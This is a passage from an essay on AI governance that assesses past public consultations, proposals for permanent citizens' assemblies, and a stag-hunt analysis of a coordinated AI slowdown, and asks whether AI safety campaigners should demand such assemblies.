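| UK regulator's juries, 2019 | Partly; commissioned for its guidance | None known | Yes, passage on context | Probably |
| West Midlands ethics committee, 2020 | Advisory role only | None known | System not used | Doubtful |
| UK People's Panel, 2023 | No | None known | None known | n/a |
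| US ranking of AI safety priorities, 2023 | Yes, from OpenAI | Partly | None named | n/a |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | None known | None known | Yes, one principle | Probably |
| Meta's chatbot forum, 2023 | None known | None known | Only on Meta's word | Unclear |
| Australian consultation, 2023 | None known | Partly | Partly, advisory group | Unclear |
| Colombian consultation, 2024 | None known | None known | None found | n/a |
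| US consultation on downloadable models, 2024 | None known | None known | None found | n/a |
| Taiwan's deliberation, 2024 | Partly; results sent on | None known | Possibly, deepfake disclosure | Main measures were planned |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | None known | None known | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, 2025 | None known | Mostly | Yes, amended wording | Probably |
| Canadian consultation, 2025 | None known | None known | Unclear | Unclear |
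| San Diego's privacy board, 2025 | Partly; law requires review | Partly | Some changes promised | Unclear |
| Snohomish County assembly, 2026 | Yes | None known so far | None known so far | Too early |

No exercise passes all four parts. OpenAI's amendments and the British juries do best, and in both cases the commissioner was working on its own document, which outsiders could later read. Most exercises without a particular document or decision to influence have empty rows. Passing also doesn't show that a change was important. Anthropic's single principle on disability is easier to trace than anything in Taiwan's fraud law, which affected far more people.

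Snohomish County could still pass the whole test, but its council would need to answer each of the assembly's 35 recommendations, adopt at least one, and show what the county's AI rules would otherwise have been.

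## Proposals for permanent citizen bodies, and whether safety campaigners should back them

Most panels that have considered AI disbanded after delivering their reports. A permanent body would continue, replacing its citizen members at intervals. That continuity would be useful for governing frontier AI. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that citizens could both set limits on emergency powers and review officials' conduct afterwards. A one-off assembly could set the limits but would no longer exist to check whether officials had kept to them.

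### The main designs

The most ambitious plan comes from Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay of August 2026. She would prefer to hold assemblies in as many countries as possible, leading up to a global one, but fears that AI will not leave enough time. She therefore divides the work into three tiers that run at different speeds:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what they never want it to do. AI models turn the answers into a draft "constitution" within months, and show where regions disagree.
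2. People discuss the draft with each other online, helped by AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, send their results to a global assembly, which can ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

Landemore turns to the companies because ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach roughly a billion people a month. She admits that their users may not be representative, and that the outputs of AI models tend to reflect more extreme values than those of the people they would be summarising. Her partial remedy is to have several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of their disagreements. She also points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected this. But the correction took more than 130 years in the United States, and Landemore proposes the first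 tier for when there is no time for the other tiers.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a narrower body, a People's AI Constitution Council for the United States. A hundred people chosen by lot would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing. They would pick three constitutions for AI models from texts submitted by AI laboratories, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal agency, would test how models trained on each text behaved, and could reconvene the council if new capabilities made a text inadequate. Companies could ignore the council's choices, but they would lose federal contracts that required one of the three.

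Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine have argued that once AI can replace most workers, the powerful will have little reason to invest in people, much as rulers with oil revenue can neglect their citizens. Vergne's *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* responds by proposing juries chosen by lot that would work in parallel on safety, economic change, rights and global questions. A "meta-jury" would settle conflicts between them, and a public ledger would record every hearing, vote and expert briefing.

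A fourth design, by Landemore and Audrey Tang, would use a global assembly to help rival companies and governments trust each other enough to slow down.

| Proposal | Members | Powers | Information | Funding | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landemore's three tiers | AI users, then online participants, then citizens' assemblies | Write and revise a constitution for AI | No right to companies' documents | Companies at first, with public money for the assemblies | Reputation; exclusion from joint research and chip deals |
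| Landemore and Tang's witness | People who reflect humanity's diversity | Vouch for a slowdown | Evaluators would check the laboratories | Would have to leave it independent of laboratories and governments | Assurance instead of coercion |
| Vergne's juries | Citizens chosen by lot | Review four areas of AI policy | Expert briefings on a public record | Not specified | Not specified |
| Frazier's council | 100 Americans chosen by lot | Choose three constitutions | Long briefing; CAISI's tests | Not specified | Federal contracts |

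Frazier's council has the most usable source of power, since a government can set conditions on what it buys without creating a new regulator. However, its members could only choose how a model should behave, and could not object to a company building it. Most of the texts they considered would probably come from the laboratories, which have already written theirs, while a citizens' group would first have to find 100,000 supporters. CAISI would also help prepare the briefing, so an administration that opposed a slowdown could influence what members learned, or it could drop the purchasing rule altogether.

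Landemore's penalties have a different weakness. She compares her constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for violating. Countries that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or to favourable deals on computing power and chips. That could work against a middle-sized country, but the United States, where most of the leading laboratories are, would be the hardest country to punish this way because American companies design most of the best AI chips.

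### Citizens inside companies and public agencies

Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have suggested replacing or supplementing OpenAI's appointed board members with an assembly chosen from all over the world, according to Democracy Without Borders. This would solve the information problem, since directors can see confidential test results, but it might not solve the problem of power. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned as chief executive five days later, after staff and investors revolted. A hundred citizens from dozens of countries would find it even harder to resist that kind of pressure.

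Companies can also set a turnout requirement that a user vote is unlikely to meet. Frazier recalls that Facebook once let its users vote on some of its policies, and that the experiment failed because of low turnout. The result was binding only if 30 per cent of users took part, and fewer than 1 per cent did. A panel chosen by lot avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on turnout.

Public agencies have a better precedent. In 2002 NICE, which advises on which treatments the British health service should provide, set up a Citizens Council of 30 people. NICE asked it about values and left the clinical evidence to specialists. In 2006, for example, most members thought NICE should sometimes pay more to save an identifiable person in immediate danger. NICE declined to adopt this as a rule, reasoning that other patients would then go without care. Even so, the council was advising an organisation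 that was going to make the decision anyway and had to explain it.

An AI regulator could use such a council to decide how much risk is acceptable, the question on which lay people have the strongest claim to be heard. Adding AI questions to existing assemblies is cheaper and could also become permanent. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes an expert group with money to commission such work. The experts would control the agenda because they would be permanent, while the citizens would be drawn from other assemblies.

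### The stag hunt

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace of AI development and promised independent evaluators lasting access to the company's systems, similar to an employee's. Altman agreed within hours and made the same promise. Landemore and Tang argued soon afterwards that such agreement would not stop the race. Each laboratory fears its rivals will carry on, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other. American companies and officials use the race with China to argue against binding rules at home.

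Landemore and Tang compare the situation to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and the others would then go hungry. No hunter prefers the hare, but each may take one if they stop trusting the others to stay. In AI, the stag is a pace slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

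The table gives illustrative payoffs for two laboratories, or two countries.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does best to make the same choice as B, so A's decision depends on *p*, the probability that B will slow down. Slowing down is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A should slow down only if *p* is above two thirds.

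Landemore and Tang want to raise that confidence with verification and a witness that every side believes. The evaluators would provide some of the verification, but the laboratories engage them and define the risk thresholds, so their word would not reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly independent of both laboratories and states.

This works only if the players are in a stag hunt. Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each player, while racing alone is worth 6 if all goes well and 0 if it causes a catastrophe. Racing alone is then the better choice if the chance of catastrophe is below one in three. If a catastrophe counts as −20 instead of 0, the threshold falls to about 8 per cent. A government that puts the risk at 1 per cent would still prefer to race, even if it fully trusted its rival to slow down. The game is then a prisoner's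 dilemma, in which assurance does not help. Landemore and Tang assume that a lead which might ruin everyone is worth less than a shared slowdown, but much of the dispute over AI is about how large that risk is.

Even in a true stag hunt, an assembly without inspectors would add little, because it can condemn only the violations it finds out about. Suppose public condemnation would lower a cheat's payoff by one point, by angering voters, staff or allies. If the assembly discovered every violation, racing alone would be worth 2, and A would need to be only 50 per cent sure of B instead of 67. If it discovered one in ten, the expected loss would be a tenth of a point, and A would still need to be about 65 per cent sure.

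Outside punishment can also undo the arrangement. Austin reports that President Trump threatened the frontier companies with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down. If that punishment took one point from each company that slowed down, slowing together would be worth 3, no more than racing alone, and no amount of trust would make it the better choice. In late September the companies' leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that lets them meet to set safety standards. In Austin's reading, the administration can still use competition law against any coordination it dislikes.

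It is also hard to see why Beijing would believe a witness that foreign civil society groups had assembled, or why Washington would believe Chinese members who might not be free to speak. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own inspectors, whom each side sent to the other's bases under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles.

An assembly could do more within a country, where it could give political cover to a leader who already wanted an agreement. It could also make verification less dependent on the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are creating a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate tests before release and reports of incidents. Austin objects that the authority is modelled on the self-regulating body for American stockbrokers, which works because a federal agency supervises it, while nobody would supervise the new authority. A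 citizens' panel could not replace a federal agency, but a law could entitle it to read the authority's incident reports, choose some of the evaluators and set the level of risk they test against. None of the four proposals includes a legal right to see a company's confidential records, and a citizen witness without that right would have little to report.

### Permanent bodies in Belgium and Paris

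Belgium's German-speaking community of about 80,000 people has had a permanent citizens' dialogue since 2019. Its parliament voted unanimously for the system. A Citizens' Council of 24 people, who serve for 18 months, chooses the subjects. Separate assemblies of 25 to 50 people, drawn by lot, then write recommendations on them. Members of parliament and the responsible minister must discuss the recommendations with the citizens and give reasons for any they reject. Subjects have included nursing care, education and housing.

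Splitting the work this way takes agenda control away from politicians, who may suggest a subject but can't stop the council from choosing another. The first assembly also resumed in autumn 2020 after the pandemic interrupted it that spring. But the council recruits from people who have already sat in an assembly, so it probably attracts the most enthusiastic, and parliament provides its staff and budget. In such a small place, many citizens will also know a member of parliament personally, which makes them harder to ignore than they would be for a government of 300 million people.

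Paris is a better guide to what a large city can do. In her essay in the collection by Barry and colleagues, Claudia Chwalisz credits much of the permanent assembly's success to its inclusion in the city council's rules since 2021. Opposition parties could attend every full meeting. Some city departments doubted at first that ordinary people could improve on the work of experienced officials, but according to Chwalisz the quality of the citizens' work has begun to change how those departments operate. Chwalisz is a supporter who helped set up the permanent bodies in both places, and her main source on Paris is the assembly's secretary general, so a sceptical department might give a different account.

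Neither body has yet shown that it could survive a hostile government. The same Socialist-led majority created the Paris assembly and passed the citizens' bill on homelessness, but a later majority could rewrite the rules. The Belgian parliament could likewise repeal its decree.

Michigan has given a randomly chosen body stronger protection. In 2018, voters amended the state's constitution so that a commission of 13 people, drawn by lot from applicants, sets the boundaries of electoral districts. *Bagenstos on sortition in the Michigan Independent Citizens Redistricting Commission* introduces an article by the law professor Sam Bagenstos, who notes that the amendment excludes political insiders and guarantees the commission funding and its own lawyers. The commission's decisions are final unless a court overturns them, so politicians cannot simply ignore it.

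The commission also shows where capture is likely. In 2023 federal judges threw out 13 districts around Detroit because the commission, following its consultants' advice, had relied too heavily on race in drawing them. Amateurs who serve for a limited time will often defer to their specialist advisers, and regular replacement makes this worse because the staff stay while the members leave. A company that wanted to influence a standing body on AI would therefore do better to court the small office that writes the briefings than the citizens themselves.

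Members can partly protect themselves by choosing their own advisers and running more of the process. *NPR / Planet Money Coverage of Sortition & Citizens’ Assembly in Connecticut* describes an assembly that set its own agenda and made high-level decisions about how it worked, to a degree Landemore considers unprecedented, though it still had a lead facilitator.

### Reasons for safety campaigners to demand an assembly

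Public concern about AI is widespread but vague. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix 2026) compares five national polls in which 55 to 77 per cent of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In another poll, which Austin cites, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. An assembly could show which measures people would still want after hearing the trade-offs of each, which these polls do not show.

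Its members would also be harder to dismiss than the people now asking for a slowdown. Trump has said that "negative forces" are raising the subject. Critics can accuse AI companies of wanting rules that shut out competitors, and can point out that many safety groups depend on the same few donors. Neither charge applies to people chosen by lot. Irish politicians had avoided liberalising the abortion law for decades. In 2017 a citizens' assembly recommended a more liberal law than many of them had expected, and the following year 66 per cent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly contributed by giving cautious politicians something to cite, though campaigners had also been working on the issue for years.

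Assemblies could also keep politicians working on AI risk after news coverage moves on. In September 2026, within days of Amodei's appeal, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon both called for stronger oversight of AI, and Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). By the end of the month, attention had shifted to the voluntary accord at the White House. A standing body with a fixed date for the government's reply would have forced politicians to return to the question. People as far apart politically as Sanders and Bannon might also find it easier to support an assembly than to agree on a law.

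### What climate campaigners got

Climate campaigners have already tried this strategy. Extinction Rebellion, a protest movement that began in Britain in 2018, demanded that the government create a citizens' assembly on climate and "be led by" its decisions. In April 2019 its supporters blocked roads in central London for more than a week. That June, six committees of the House of Commons announced Climate Assembly UK, probably partly because of the protests.

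Climate Assembly UK differed from the assembly that Extinction Rebellion had asked for. It was commissioned by parliamentary committees, which can question ministers but don't make policy. The committees asked its 108 members how Britain should reach net zero emissions by 2050, so the members could not choose the deadline, which the campaigners wanted to be 2025. The members recommended taxing frequent flyers more heavily, but they also accepted that air travel could grow by 25 to 50 per cent by 2050, which few in Extinction Rebellion would have chosen.

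In Scotland the movement had a seat on the group that oversaw a national climate assembly. It left in November 2020, shortly before the first meeting, because it thought the programme would not convey the urgency of the problem. The campaigners thereby lost their say over the evidence, but the assembly went ahead and made 81 recommendations, and the Scottish government responded to them the following year.

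French campaigners got closest to power. The film-maker Cyril Dion helped persuade President Macron to hold the Citizens' Convention for Climate and became one of its guarantors, who were meant to protect its independence. When the government weakened many of the proposals, Dion organised a petition to defend them. Macron replied that the citizens' text was not holy scripture. Dion had good reason to complain, but ministers must have found it easy to portray him as partisan because he was both a guarantor and a campaigner.

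In 2023, the German protest group Last Generation demanded a council chosen by lot to plan how the country would stop using fossil fuels by 2030. The government refused. The national parliament set up its first citizens' assembly that year, but on nutrition.

The climate movement helped make citizens' assemblies normal, and several assemblies produced detailed policies. But the movement repeatedly found that securing an assembly did not give it control over the question the assembly was asked, let alone the response. Safety campaigners would face the same problem with less public evidence to rely on. Climate assemblies began from decades of published science and a target already in law, while an assembly on frontier AI would have to start by hearing experts disagree about whether the danger is real.

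### Reasons to put the effort elsewhere

The obvious objection to assemblies is that they usually take many months. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, wants the US Congress to quickly set up a bipartisan commission from government and the private sector, and to require embedded independent reviewers right away. But one of her precedents, the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, took about 20 months to report, longer than most assemblies. Its main advantage was the power to demand documents and testimony, including secret material. Congress is far more likely to give such powers to former officials than to a hundred ordinary citizens.

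DemocracyNext sees some merit in slowness, because deliberation might slow decisions just enough to take safety into account. That holds only if the company or government waits for the result before deciding. If it doesn't wait, deliberation delays the advice without slowing the decision.

Participants may also reach conclusions that safety campaigners dislike. The Swiss assembly, for instance, made no proposal about losing control of AI. If an assembly heard about that danger at length and then voted for faster medical research, it would be a serious setback for people who want a pause, because their opponents would cite the vote for years.

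Sponsors can damage an assembly's credibility before it meets. If a foundation that funds research on AI catastrophe also paid for the assembly, reporters would rightly look for its influence on the choice of witnesses. Company money would raise the same suspicion of bias, but in the opposite direction. Voters may also reasonably mistake a "citizens' assembly on AI" for another campaign if they have heard of the Pro-Human Assembly, an event where Sanders and Bannon spoke.

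The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues more broadly that research on AI and democracy has concentrated on short-lived groups chosen by lot, and should pay more attention to the lasting publics that shape how people act together. For a campaign, these would include unions, churches, parents' groups and parties. A union can call a strike, and a parents' group can turn out to vote at the next election, whereas an assembly disbands after producing a report that the government may ignore. Lafont's objection supports the same conclusion, since a campaign that relies on a panel's authority may stop trying to persuade everyone else.

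A group that wants frontier companies to pause within the next year should not make an assembly its main demand. Its recommendations would probably come too late, and a government that opposes a slowdown would welcome the delay. Assemblies suit groups working on something slower, such as a law on how much risk a company may impose on the public or a permanent authority to license dangerous models. Those rules will have to survive several elections, and informed public support would help them last. Even these groups should keep lobbying and organising in the meantime, because a legislator who is ready to support a safety bill doesn't need to wait for an assembly.

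### Backing the process without choosing the answer

Extinction Rebellion's demand had a deadline, and Last Generation's had a deadline and a goal. A safety group could instead ask for an assembly on how fast companies should develop frontier AI, and accept "faster" as a possible answer. It would have to say so publicly before the members met. It could still argue against the result afterwards, but not claim that a process it had praised was rigged.

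The group would also have to give up control of the evidence. People who think the danger is exaggerated should have as much say over the question and the witnesses as those who fear extinction. Campaigners should appear as witnesses, but should not serve as guarantors or facilitators, or work in the office that prepares the briefing.

Public money would be best, preferably committed for several years at a time so that a minister could not cut it off after an awkward report. If private donors had to pay for a first attempt, they could contribute to a common fund before anyone had written the question. No donor should provide more than a quarter of the money, and some of it should come from people who want faster AI development. This would be difficult to arrange, but if none of them will contribute, organisers should ask whether the design looks fair to anyone but its supporters.

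Campaigners can lobby freely for the assembly's powers, because these don't favour any particular conclusion. The most valuable would be a legal right to see safety test results and incident reports, under conditions that keep dangerous details secret, and a deadline for the government to respond to each recommendation. A group that wanted these powers only for an assembly likely to agree with it would be campaigning for a particular conclusion.
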